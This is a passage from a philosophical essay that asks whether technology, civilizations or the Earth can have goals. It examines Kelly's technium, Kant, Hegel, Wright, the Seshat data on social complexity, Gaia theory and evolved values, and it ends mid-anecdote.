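A river tends to reach the sea, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that goal-directed behaviour has two marks: plasticity, the ability to reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, the ability to correct for disturbances. A marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back after a nudge. Nagel therefore also required that the correction not follow automatically from the disturbance. The marble fails this requirement because pushing it up the side of the bowl is enough to make gravity pull it back. A heating system with a thermostat meets it, because a drop in temperature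 doesn't by itself warm the room, which stays cold if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the boiler.

Kelly's plant does well on this test. When light comes from one side, a growth hormone collects on the shaded side of the stem and makes the cells there lengthen faster, so the stem bends towards the light. If someone turns the pot round, the stem bends the other way. This mechanism also has a function, because seedlings that leaned towards the light grew better and left more offspring.

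A robot that Kelly saw at Willow Garage, a robotics company in California, could find an electrical outlet and plug itself in. When Kelly stood between it and an outlet, he could tell that it would go round him. Its sensors registered the outlet and the obstacle, and its program changed the route. To show that the technium wants something in the same way, Kelly would have to identify what registers, for example, a fall in the diversity of technology, and what then raises it again.

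He instead draws a comparison from mathematics, saying that complex systems gravitate towards attractors, states that pull a system in "no matter where it starts". But many systems have several attractors, and where such a system ends up depends on where it starts. For example, a quantity *x* that changes at the rate *x* − *x*³ rises towards 1 if it starts at 0.1, but falls towards −1 if it starts at −0.1. Similarly, every country settles on one side of the road for driving, but which side depends on its history.

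A trend can arise even when nothing pushes in its direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this point about the complexity of living things. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could hardly become simpler but could become more complex. If many lineages start at zero and move one step up or down at random in each generation, except that a lineage at zero has to move up, their average height after 100 generations is about eight steps. Technology also began with simple tools, so to find a real push towards complexity, researchers would have to check whether already complex technologies become more complex more often than they become simpler.

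Kelly's own forecasts do not settle this. In 2010 he bet that most technology would stay simple, because simple things work. When Cooperman asked him about it in 2023, he said we now seem to be moving towards a world where no single person can understand the most complex things people use in a day. He may well be right, but the most complex lineage also keeps getting more complex in the random version.

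There is also only one technium. People copy some knives more than others because they cut better, so a feature of a knife can have a function. The technium has no parents or competitors, so its diversity did not arise because diverse techniums were copied more. It could be a by-product of what happens to individual tools. Kelly admits that a sample of one gives few reliable rules and would like to study a hundred alien civilizations. In *Still Out of Control*, a look back at his 1994 book on self-organising systems, Kelly (2026) conceded that nobody has a decent theory of why such systems work.

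### Faster chips and a banned insecticide

Moore's law is probably the best trend for testing Kelly's claim, because it is so regular. As Kelly states it, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months while their cost halves. Gordon Moore, who noticed the trend, and the engineer Carver Mead thought it was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies learned from it what they had to achieve next. Kelly disagrees. He points out that computing power was growing in this way before anyone noticed, and he thinks the curve would have been much the same if someone had invented the silicon chip in Stalin's Russia.

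The early figures suggest that belief in Moore's law was not necessary to start the trend. But armies and businesses were already paying for faster calculation, so the figures do not show that the trend was independent of what people wanted. The Soviet Union developed a chip industry after Stalin's death, but it fell behind the American one, and Soviet planners came to rely heavily on copying Western designs. The copying makes this an imperfect test, but the Soviet case hardly supports the idea that the same curve appears under any economic system.

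Moore's law is a better example of correction after a disturbance. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer make chips faster in the usual way because the chips became too hot, so they put several processors on each chip instead. They changed their method while pursuing a fairly stable goal, but the goal was their own. Their engineers measured the heat and looked for a way round it, and their customers would not have paid much for new computers that were no better than the old ones. The industry also published joint roadmaps that set out what it had to achieve and by when. A trend that continued even though the people involved had no use for it and were trying to stop it would be better evidence that technology itself wants something.

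We can look for such a trend by studying a ban. Farmers sprayed the insecticide DDT on a huge scale after the Second World War, and it poisoned wildlife. The United States banned most uses in 1972, and an international treaty later restricted DDT to controlling insects that carry disease. Kelly approves of this. He says that no technology is bad, though it can be given the wrong job, and that killing malarial mosquitoes around houses is a better job for DDT than protecting cotton.

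If technology had been aiming at the widespread use of DDT, farms should have gone back to it after the ban, but they mostly did not. They switched to other insecticides. Farmers still had insects to kill and chemical companies still had products to sell, which is enough to explain the switch without supposing that technology was aiming at chemical pest control and recovered it by another route. If we can wait to see what happened before deciding whether the goal was "DDT" or "pest control", we can always find something that survived and call it the goal.

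Kelly's claim that technologies almost never go extinct has a similar problem, because he counts any technology that people could revive as surviving. By that standard, DDT would survive a total ban as long as someone kept the recipe. His forecasts can be just as hard to prove wrong. When he first tried virtual reality in 1989, he felt sure it would change the world within five years, but in 2023 he told Noahpinion that it was in about the same state as before. He attributed this to enthusiasts' poor judgement. He also said that critics who think cryptocurrency doesn't work should perhaps add the word "yet".

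### Independence as a loss of control

Earlier writers had also described technology as independent of human wishes, but they thought this was a disaster. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about *technique*, meaning all the methods that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency. It includes advertising and office management as well as machines. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul argued that once one method is measurably the most efficient, people no longer really choose it. A company that keeps a slower method may lose its customers to one that does not. Technique also causes problems that people then try to solve with more technique, such as using traffic engineering to manage the traffic that cars create.

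Ellul, one of the writers best known for calling technology autonomous, argued in a later book that technology grows out of whatever already exists, without being directed towards any end. His view contradicts Kelly's title. It is also easier to defend, because people can lose control of a process that has no goal, such as a landslide.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For instance, an electricity company that has built too large a power station might advertise electric heating and lobby for higher consumption to create the demand that the station was supposed to meet. A loop like this might pass Nagel's tests, since the company notices when sales fall and responds. But the loop depends on managers and officials, who have wants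 in the ordinary sense.

The historian Thomas Hughes wrote in 1989 that large technological systems acquire "a momentum—almost a life—of their own". Early Indications' *Review Essay* (2010) quotes this passage in a critical discussion of Kelly's book. Hughes also mentions in the passage engineers, managers and others with a vested interest in such systems. Their jobs and investments could account for much of what Kelly calls self-perpetuation.

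Kelly told Noahpinion that the idea of the technium came partly from reading critics such as Winner and the American writer Lewis Mumford, along with Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He found their arguments for the system's independence convincing but rejected their view that it is hostile to people. He sees technology as a continuation of evolution that gives people more choices, and he believes that progress is this increase in choice. Mumford, however, had insisted in 1934 that the system was not independent. He used the phrase "the machine" for almost everything that Kelly would later call the technium, and he argued that its effects depended on the groups who exploited it.

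### Who does the choosing?

Winner gave a good example of such a group in a 1980 essay. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine and tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machines were expensive and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of farm jobs disappeared. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. But saying that technology wanted bigger farms would leave out that a public university paid for the research and that large growers gained from it.

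The reviewer in Early Indications makes this complaint about Kelly's whole book. Kelly names three forces that shape technology: its preordained development, its past and society's "collective free will". The reviewer asks what a collective free will could be. He also notes that profit, war and governments play remarkably little part in Kelly's account, although armies paid for interchangeable musket parts and nuclear weapons, and companies spend heavily on persuading people to want things. He also thinks the definition of the technium is too broad to be useful, because if it includes markets and parliaments as well as machines, nobody can ask how markets and parliaments affect it.

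*A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants*, published on The Society Pages by a critic from science and technology studies, focuses on the people technology harms. Kelly argues that technology does slightly more good than harm, and that even a tenth of a per cent more each year will build a civilization over centuries. Growth of 0.1 per cent a year does double a quantity in about 700 years, but an average can rise while some people lose badly, and the reviewer points to the factory workers who assemble tablets for people in Palo Alto. He adds that poor communities often lack the means to prove that a chemical is harming them, so a rule that requires proof of harm will tend to protect the manufacturer.

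He also quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, whose 2011 review in The New Republic mocked Kelly for advising companies such as Halliburton and ended, "Perhaps this is what technology wants." Kelly's clients don't make his argument wrong, but Morozov's joke raises a practical problem with it, since a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people believe its product was coming anyway.

Kelly thinks people should try new technologies at once, keep assessing them and quickly correct any harm. Reagle (2010), in a review also titled *What Technology Wants*, describes this position more accurately than the Society Pages reviewer, who goes too far in saying that Kelly wants everyone to leave technology alone. Reagle's main complaint is that Kelly barely engages with decades of scholarship on whether technology determines history.

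Kelly answers such critics mostly by describing how people steer technology. He told Noahpinion that users steer a technology by what they choose to do with it, governments by regulating it and entrepreneurs by inventing alternatives. He thinks regulation is often necessary but usually comes too early, before anyone knows what a technology will do. This position is reasonable, but it returns the choices to people and organisations. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same interview, that laws against copying are "a losing game" because information wants to be copied. Copying is cheap and many people want free music, which may be enough to explain why such laws fail.

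Kelly's recent remarks on AI bring him closer to the critics. In an interview from about 2025, reported in Leyden's *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, he said that people should talk about AIs in the plural because AI is not a monolithic force. He compared AI to industrialisation, where one soon has to discuss particular machines with different effects. Critics of the technium could likewise argue that technology is not a monolithic force and that particular technologies have to be discussed separately.

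Kelly's essay *Swarm Intelligence*, published on The Technium in October 2026, describes a possible world fifty years from now in which countless small AIs form a superorganism that no company or government controls. He still expects some institutions to control bottlenecks, and thinks people will have to manage the whole with fences and permissions, much as they tend a garden. In another recent essay, he made nearly the same point about AI that his critics had made about technology in general. He wrote that much criticism of AI is "really just a criticism of capitalism", since it concerns who benefits, who trains the systems and who decides what they are for.

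Kelly's solution is for everyone to own an AI. He estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability halves every six or seven months, so that within about a decade an individual could afford to train a model as good as today's best. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of roughly 140,000 to a million in ten years, and a model that costs ten billion dollars to train today would cost roughly 10,000 to 70,000 dollars. But large companies would have the same savings and could build something far better, as Kelly partly concedes when he says that the owner would be stuck with today's AI. Whether people can own even that much will also depend on what companies sell and what governments allow.

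## Can a civilization have a purpose?

Kelly's technium is a late version of a much older idea, that human history as a whole has a direction although nobody is steering it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant famously stated this idea in 1784, in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*. He observed that the yearly marriage figures for a large country are about as regular as the weather, even though nobody marries to keep them steady. He suggested that history might be similarly regular. In his view, people and nations pursue their own aims, often against one another, and unknowingly advance an aim of nature, the full development of human reason.

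The process depends on what Kant called "unsocial sociability". People need company but also want their own way, and rivalry over honour, power and property makes them develop talents that contented people would leave unused. He compared them to trees in a wood, which grow tall and straight because each must outgrow its neighbours to reach the light. Kant expected war to have a similar effect on states, exhausting them until they joined a federation with common laws.

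Kant offered this as a guiding idea for historians, not as a discovery, and he admitted that experience so far revealed only a little of any such plan. His example of the trees also shows a gap in the idea. A tall trunk helps a tree that stands among other tall trees, but if every tree in the wood were half as tall, each would get about as much light while growing less timber. The height comes from competition between the trees and doesn't benefit the wood as a whole. Rivalry between people could likewise produce a striking trend that serves no purpose for humanity as a whole.

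G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on history in Berlin in the 1820s, dropped Kant's caution and held that reason really does govern history, and that history is progress in the consciousness of freedom. In his account, people in the ancient East knew that one man, the ruler, was free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some people were, and modern Christian Europe knew that everyone is. Hegel thought that reason achieves its ends through people's passions, and he called this the cunning of reason. Julius Caesar, for example, fought to protect his position from his enemies, and in doing so replaced the Roman Republic with one-man rule. Hegel thought the next stage of history required this change, and Caesar's assassins could not undo it.

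Hegel chose the result first and then found the events that led to it. If Caesar had lost and the Republic had lasted another century, a follower of Hegel could have found the cunning of reason in that outcome instead. Elster made the same complaint about Marxists who picked the time span after seeing the evidence.

### Wright's argument for a higher purpose

The American journalist Robert Wright tried to supply the missing mechanism in *Nonzero* (1999). As Scialabba (2026) summarises it, Wright argues that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favours cooperation. The title comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's gain is another's loss, but in a non-zero-sum game the players can all gain or all lose. Wright's examples include the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, who mostly foraged in separate families. Some of their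 rabbit nets were far too long for one family to handle, so several families hunted together under a temporary leader.

Wright thinks new techniques keep creating opportunities like this. Writing and money, for instance, let strangers cooperate over long distances. Societies that organise to take these opportunities become richer and stronger, and the others copy them or lose out. Even war contributes, because people on the same side have a strong reason to work together. None of this requires a purpose, but in Blair's *Interview with Robert Wright*, Wright said that biological and cultural evolution together show "a morally rich directionality", which he took to suggest some higher purpose.

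Wright was partly following Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought that human minds were joining into a thinking layer around the Earth, the "noosphere". A passage of the book reproduced in Metanexus' *Nonzero* shows that Wright wanted to explain the trend Teilhard described scientifically, but did not think that doing so had to remove its spiritual meaning.

Wright's most careful argument compares the history of life with the growth of an embryo. He set it out in an article for the religion website Beliefnet in 2004. It runs roughly as follows:

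1. The complicated working parts of an animal show that it had a designer of some sort. Since Darwin, biologists have known that the designer is natural selection.
2. This designer also gave the animal a goal, which is to pass on its genes.
3. A fertilised egg divides, and its descendants become muscle cells, brain cells and so on. This steady movement towards a working whole is itself a sign of design.
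4. Life on Earth also began with a single cell, whose descendants specialised. Trees now work like lungs, and humanity is becoming something like a brain.
5. The direction of evolution is therefore some evidence that natural selection is itself a product of design.

Wright added that the designer might be another process like natural selection, working on a cosmic scale, and need not be a god or even a mind. He also distanced himself from the intelligent design movement, because he thinks natural selection alone can produce organisms.

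The article became notorious because Wright announced in it that Dennett, who had spent years denying that evolution has a purpose, had changed his mind on camera. The two had recorded a long interview in 2003. In the transcript published in *Gotcha!...?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004), Wright asks whether evolution would count "to any extent" in favour of design if it turned out to have properties like those of a maturing organism. Dennett pauses and says, "Yeah, I guess," which Wright treats as a concession.

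Dennett protested at once in a statement, *From Daniel Dennett* (2004), on the blogger Andrew Sullivan's website. He said that he had accepted only a conditional claim, and had insisted earlier in the same interview that natural selection lacks the properties in question. In his reply on Beliefnet, he called the episode a miscommunication. He thought Wright had been unwise to publish his interpretation without checking it with him.

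Wright had already answered this in the article by claiming that Dennett had separately agreed that evolution has a direction, which would supply the missing premise. Dennett thought that evolution was fairly likely to produce an intelligent species sooner or later. But this is much weaker than the claim that evolution resembles the growth of an embryo, so he had not conceded the point.

Dennett explained why he denied the resemblance in an email to Wright that The Panda's Thumb also published. An embryo's development looks directed because natural selection shaped it. There have been countless embryos, and those that developed badly left no descendants. Dennett saw no evidence that anything had shaped natural selection as a whole in this way. Wright's argument reminded him of the Gaia hypothesis, according to which life on Earth keeps the planet fit for life. He thought the hypothesis would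 have merit if organisms had evolved to do this, but he saw no reason to think they had.

The words "to any extent" also make the concession nearly worthless. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives cosmic design a 1 per cent chance, and thinks evolution would have a 99 per cent chance of showing a direction if something had designed it and a 90 per cent chance otherwise. Seeing the direction should raise her estimate of design from 1 per cent to about 1.1. *Nonzero* itself brings the two probabilities of a direction closer together, because the better Wright explains the direction by competition and mutual gain, the more likely that direction is without a designer. He can still ask why the universe allows natural selection at all, but the direction of human history does not help answer that.

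Wright has continued to defend the idea. In *Evolution and Higher Purpose* (2016), he argued that Dawkins had demolished one argument for a higher purpose but unwittingly laid the foundation for another. *The God Test* (Wright, 2026) places artificial intelligence in a story that began with the first life on Earth, and again asks whether some larger purpose is unfolding. Undark (2026) quotes his view that the world increasingly resembles a global brain whose neurons include AIs as well as people. However, the book's practical argument, that people have to overcome their tribal habits to manage AI, no longer depends on whether the universe has a purpose. Wright also thinks this is the sort of test one would expect in a universe that had one.

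Wright's explanation of why AI develops so fast doesn't involve a purpose either. In the interview *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he describes laboratories competing with one another, companies rushing to adopt the technology before their rivals, and nations racing each other. Competition has the same effect in Kant's wood, where trees grow tall because of their neighbours.

### An economy that seeks energy

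The American economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall have proposed a less uplifting direction for history. In papers from 2013 onwards, they argued that farming made humans an "ultrasocial" species, like leafcutter ants and fungus-growing termites. In each case, groups began to produce their own food, divided up the work and became enormous. Gowdy and Krall think the human economy then became a superorganism, a society so tightly integrated that it works like a single animal. It expands by producing ever larger surpluses, even when this makes its members worse off. Many early farmers, for example, seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. In 2020 the American writer Nate Hagens described the global economy as a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism.

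Tim Garrett, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Utah, has put a number on something like this appetite. He adds up everything the world has ever produced, corrected for inflation, and calls the sum *W*. If *E* is the rate at which the world uses energy now, Garrett claims that

*E* = λ*W*,

where λ is constant. In 2020 Garrett, the mathematician Matheus Grasselli and the economist Steve Keen reported that λ had stayed close to 5.9 gigawatts per trillion US dollars, at 2010 prices, from 1980 to 2017, although *E* and *W* had both more than doubled.

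If λ is fixed, *E* must grow each year by λ times that year's production, because *W* grows by the amount produced. With production at about its 2017 level of 80 trillion dollars, the world would need some 470 gigawatts more each year, an increase of about 2.5 per cent. Energy use could level off only if people stopped producing anything.

In 2011, Danny Cullenward and three colleagues criticised an earlier version of the theory, objecting both to Garrett's economics and to the idea that physics fixes the ratio. *Psychohistory Revisited*, their paper, is named after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's novels that predicts the fate of civilizations. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. A sum over centuries changes slowly and smoothly. This one happened to grow by about 2 per cent a year in this period, so anything else that grew at about that rate would have kept a nearly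 constant ratio to it. And because *W* can only rise, the ratio falls whenever energy use does, as happened in 2020, during the pandemic, when the world used about 4 per cent less energy than the year before.

Even a constant ratio would not show that the economy seeks energy. Nagel's test for a goal is whether some mechanism registers a shortfall and corrects it, and the economy does have one. When oil becomes scarce, its price rises and companies drill more wells. But the higher price also leads people to use less energy by insulating their houses and buying smaller cars. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old-fashioned bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, and people have bought billions of them. They wanted light and were glad to get it with less energy. They may spend the savings on other things that use energy, which would help explain why total use keeps rising, but that explanation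 depends on what people want, not on the economy having a goal.

### States had rivals

A feature of a society could have a function for that society, as the broken-wing display does for plovers, if there were many societies and those with the feature outlasted or absorbed the rest. There were many societies for much of history. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, treat the world's cultures as such a population, in which groups inherit traits, borrow them and lose those that do not suit their conditions. As their theory predicts, peoples whose ancestors lived in more different environments now differ more in folklore, music and values.

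The most ambitious test of what made societies large and complex is *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022). It uses records of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE from Seshat, a databank of world history. The researchers had chosen the regions so that each part of the world included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

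The team measured complexity in three ways:

- **Scale** combined a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement.
- **Hierarchy** was the average number of levels in its army, its administration and its settlements, from village to capital.
- **Governance** counted 11 features, such as full-time judges and examinations for officials.

They then collected 17 possible causes from rival theories. Some theorists think states arose to provide something useful, such as irrigation, roads or safe markets. Others emphasise conflict between classes, war between societies, or belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. The researchers used these possible causes and each society's complexity in one century to predict its complexity in the next. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes and scored each by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra terms.

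The joint spread of iron and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor of all three measures. More productive farming also predicted all three. A long history of farming clearly predicted scale and hierarchy. The variety of a society's weapons and defences, which the team used as a sign of how much war it faced, clearly predicted hierarchy and governance but not scale. Irrigation, markets and punishing gods had no consistent effect. The best models that combined farming with public benefits trailed by 23 to 63 points, on a scoring system where a gap of ten leaves the worse model with essentially no support.

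The team's equation for scale also says something about direction. If *S* is scale this century, then scale next century is

*S*′ = −0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*C*,

plus a random error. *A* is the yield of farming in tonnes per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming began, and *C* is 0 before iron and cavalry and 2 after both arrive. A scale of 6 corresponds to a population of about a million, and each further unit means ten times as many people.

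For a society with a yield of one tonne and 3,000 years of farming, the equation settles at about 4.6, or some 36,000 people, without iron and cavalry, and at 6.0 with both. The society would achieve about two-thirds of this increase in four centuries, which fits the team's finding that very large empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry. The published coefficients are rounded, so these figures are rough, but the pattern does not depend on them. The equation contains no steady push towards larger societies, apart from the slow effect of *L*. A society grows to the size its farming and warfare support, then stays near that size until something changes. The largest empires covered about three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder spread.

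Other research gives more support to a trend. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, increases in complexity have been more common than decreases, as one would expect if something were driving societies toward complexity, rather than the random drift away from simplicity that Gould described. But societies have also shrunk and collapsed many times. Turchin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE produced no large state before 1500.

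*Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study with the same databank, found that a state's population, territory and quality of government did little to predict its military technology. World population, contact between regions, and breakthroughs such as horse riding predicted it much better. These findings count against the possibility that the result about war only reflects large states being able to afford more kinds of weapon.

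A harder problem is that the iron-and-cavalry variable came from earlier work on the large empires of Europe and Asia, many of which are also in the test. The variable could also predict the next century without being a cause. A trade route might have brought a region both horses and the wealth to build a large state, which is the kind of third factor that Elster worried about. Turchin and colleagues answer that the stateless people who first rode horses to war can hardly have done so because of distant empires. That rules out one kind of reverse causation, but a trade route could still explain both the horses and the large state.

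In 2021 several members of the Seshat team retracted a paper in Nature on gods who punish wrongdoing, after critics showed that they had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. For the 2022 study, the team instead filled gaps with repeated statistical estimates and checked how much the results varied. Independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use Seshat. Turchin and colleagues want to add many more societies from Africa and the Americas, and accept that these could change the results.

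If they are right, large, centralised states spread through selection, much as helpful groups can outgrow unhelpful ones. But some people also wanted such states. When European ships brought guns to Hawaii, a chief called Kamehameha used them to conquer the other islands. He could see for himself that a larger kingdom was better for him. Selection could explain why there came to be so many large kingdoms, including those whose rulers would have been content with less.

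### Humanity has none

Humanity as a whole has no rivals, which was also the problem with the technium. If each of a hundred valleys has its own kingdom, some can fall while others spread. If conquest and trade merge the hundred into one, selection between kingdoms can no longer explain what that one does next. Companies, religions and governments still compete inside it, but what helps one of them win may be useless or harmful to all of them together.

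Biologists have argued about this for decades because of the Gaia hypothesis, which the scientist James Lovelock developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. Lovelock noticed that Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years even though the sun has grown hotter, and proposed that living things regulate the planet's temperature and chemistry. Critics replied that natural selection could not have produced such regulation, because Earth has no competitors or offspring and so belongs to no population of planets in which the well-regulated ones could have multiplied.

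The Canadian biologist W. Ford Doolittle was one of the first to make this objection, in 1981, and later tried to answer it. His *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* argues that differences in persistence can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. For example, a thousand planets might have life, and on half of them living things might happen to stabilise the climate. If life had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each period on the stable planets and a 10 per cent chance on the others, it would survive after 50 periods on about 303 stable planets and three others. Nearly every planet that still had life would then have a stabilising mechanism, although no planet had reproduced.

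This explains why a survivor is likely to be stable, but it can't improve a mechanism step by step. When a plover inherits a useful habit, thousands of descendants can add to it, but a planet has only one history. Doolittle answers that a system that lasts longer has more time to pick up further stabilising features. That is true, but it also has more time to pick up harmful ones, and there is no population in which to discard them. He claims only that Gaia would have more stabilising features than chance and ordinary selection would produce, not that it is as well organised as an animal.

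In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle suggests two other ways to extend the theory. One is to treat the relation between parts and wholes as a kind of reproduction. The other builds on Dawkins's view of evolution as a contest between genes, but treats a pattern of activity as the thing that persists, rather than the organisms that carry it out. For example, many species of bacteria can take part in the nitrogen cycle, so the cycle continues when one species replaces another. Doolittle has compared this to a song that outlives its singers. Human institutions are similar. Banking has outlived its early bankers because it gives new people a reason to take it up.

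Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish selection by survival, as in the thousand planets, from sequential selection, in which a single system goes through a series of states. Unstable states soon collapse and stable ones last, so the system is likely to be in a stable state at any given time. Arthur and Wilkinson think Doolittle's work helps show what a full theory of Gaia would need, though they also criticise it.

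Persistence is a weaker basis for purpose than reproduction, as Dennett's account shows. Stones on frozen ground can keep their pattern for a long time, but he did not think the pattern was for anything. Doolittle would have to say how a stable climate differs from a stable pattern of stones. He might answer that living things produce the climate and depend on it, which is a real difference but not a difference in persistence.

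Humanity fits the theory even less well than Gaia. A tightly connected world economy is a few centuries old at most, so there has been little time for fragile versions to fail and durable ones to last. Anyone who asks why their civilization has survived must belong to one that has, even if most civilizations like it failed. Our civilization's survival so far is therefore poor evidence that it has features for surviving.

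### Unity of purpose

Perhaps a thing can be an agent without being a product of selection among things of its kind. In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez similarly argue that the Earth can be an organism even though it belongs to no population, and that critics of Gaia have confused organisms with the individuals that take part in natural selection. A defender of the superorganism could make the same argument about humanity.

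In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the British philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a condition that also applies to civilizations. He argued that biologists may treat an evolved thing as an agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose, which means that its parts or traits contribute to a single overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and claws all help it to survive and breed, so one can sensibly ask what the hawk is trying to do. If each part had its own goal, that question would have no single answer.

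Even animals meet this condition imperfectly. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A father passes it to about 90 per cent of his young, rather than the usual half. Young that inherit two copies often die or are sterile. The rest of the mouse's genes would do better without it. But conflicts like this are rare enough that biologists can usually ignore them.

An ant colony is a little less unified. Most workers do not breed, so their genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen, and workers gain when the colony gathers more food or defends its nest. But their genetic interests can differ from hers over the balance of sons and daughters. If the queen has mated once, ants' unusual genetics mean that a worker shares three-quarters of her genes with each sister but only a quarter with each brother. Selection then favours workers that put three times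 as much food and care into sisters as into brothers, while the queen, equally related to both, does best with an even split. In one European wood ant, workers in such colonies kill many of their brothers. The colony is still a good candidate for an agent when we explain where it looks for food, but a poor one when we explain how many males it raises.

A state has much less biological unity than an ant colony, since its citizens have their own children, careers and beliefs. It partly makes up for this with organisation. A parliament can vote for a policy, a treasury can pay for it and courts can punish officials who ignore it. A state can therefore have a held value in the ordinary sense, which no ant colony can. But it can also lose its unity quickly. In 1990 Yugoslavia had one army, and by the end of 1991 that army was fighting the forces of Croatia, one of the country's republics.

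In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) asked whether human society is becoming a higher-level individual, as single cells once joined to form animals. He looked at archaeological and historical evidence from the past 12,000 years, during which the largest society grew from hundreds of people to billions. People have depended almost completely on the work of others since the city-states of Mesopotamia, and connections between people have multiplied in recent decades.

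These are good measures of how much people need one another, but people who need one another can still have opposite goals. Oil exporters and importers need each other, but exporters want a high price and importers want a low one. Nations also differ from the cells in an animal's body, which all pass on their genes by the same route, and one nation can gain while humanity as a whole loses. By Okasha's standard, humanity is not in general an agent, however closely trade connects it.

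A civilization can still act together on particular matters. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which then killed around two million people a year. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported it during the Cold War. Governments agreed on the aim, paid for the vaccine and sent teams to find the remaining cases, and in 1980 the organization declared the disease eradicated. Nearly the whole of civilization had this purpose, and people could say what it was, who had adopted it and when they had achieved it.

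## Is what selection favours anyone's value?

The governments that eradicated smallpox got the result they wanted. But selection can produce a result that nobody wants, and in animals and people it usually does so by making them want other things.

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, popularised a short statement of this point, that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". He adapted the phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its effects, and an organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it leaves. An animal keeps doing what gave its ancestors many descendants, even where this no longer has that effect.

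Contraception is the standard example of people not valuing what selection favours. People enjoy sex because ancestors who enjoyed it left more children. When reliable contraceptives became available, hundreds of millions of people began using them to enjoy sex without having children. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would offer to pay sperm banks to take his donations, but sperm banks usually have to pay their donors.

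Many people do want children, and that wish is closer to fitness than a wish for sex. But couples often stop at two when they could afford five, and some adopt children who carry none of their genes. Selection might narrow this gap over time. Suppose that one person in ten inherits a strong wish for a large family, and that these people have 2.6 children on average while everyone else has 2. If children take after their parents, people with the strong wish will make up about 60 per cent of the population after ten generations. Selection would then have made the wish for a large family common, but that is still not a wish for fitness, since a couple who adopted six children would satisfy it without leaving any descendants.

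### Inner substitutes for selection

The American psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious selectors" for the likes and dislikes that organisms have in place of a wish for fitness, because they sort an organism's possible actions before natural selection can. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of an animal that bites into a bitter, poisonous berry and spits it out. If animals could not taste the bitterness, some would swallow the berry and die, and after many generations only those that avoided such berries for some other reason would be left. Taste does the same sorting immediately, and the animal survives.

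Heylighen finds simpler selectors in bacteria, which change direction when food becomes scarcer, and even in cell membranes, which let some molecules in and keep others out. Selectors that evolved later tend to act further in advance. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, but an animal that can imagine the pain walks round it.

A preference can help an animal survive without being a preference for survival. Suppose an animal finds 100 berries, of which 20 are poisonous, and that 18 of the poisonous berries and 8 of the harmless ones taste bitter. By spitting out the bitter ones, it avoids nine-tenths of the poison and loses only a tenth of the food. If the animal is moved to an island where the poisonous berries are sweet and the harmless ones bitter, it will eat the poison and leave the food. It is still satisfying the same preference, so that preference was always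 for a taste.

Preferences like these are real, and many of people's strongest attachments, such as those to their children and friends, probably grew out of them. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which is broader than a held value because it requires no reasons or considered endorsement. He also writes that living things have evolved a value system "aimed at maximizing their fitness". This wording conflates the function of a preference, which is to promote fitness, with its object, such as a sweet berry or a healthy child.

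He compares faulty selectors to exam scores. If officials judge a school by its scores, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores stop being a good measure of learning. The comparison helps only up to a point, because somebody wanted the pupils to learn and can complain that teaching to the test defeats that purpose. Natural selection has no purpose, so a couple who use contraception aren't defeating anyone's.

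### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Culture may also give people values that promote something they never think about. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the British archaeologist and historian Ian Morris starts from a meeting in a Greek village in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student on Morris's excavation asked why she wasn't riding, the man said that she didn't have a donkey.

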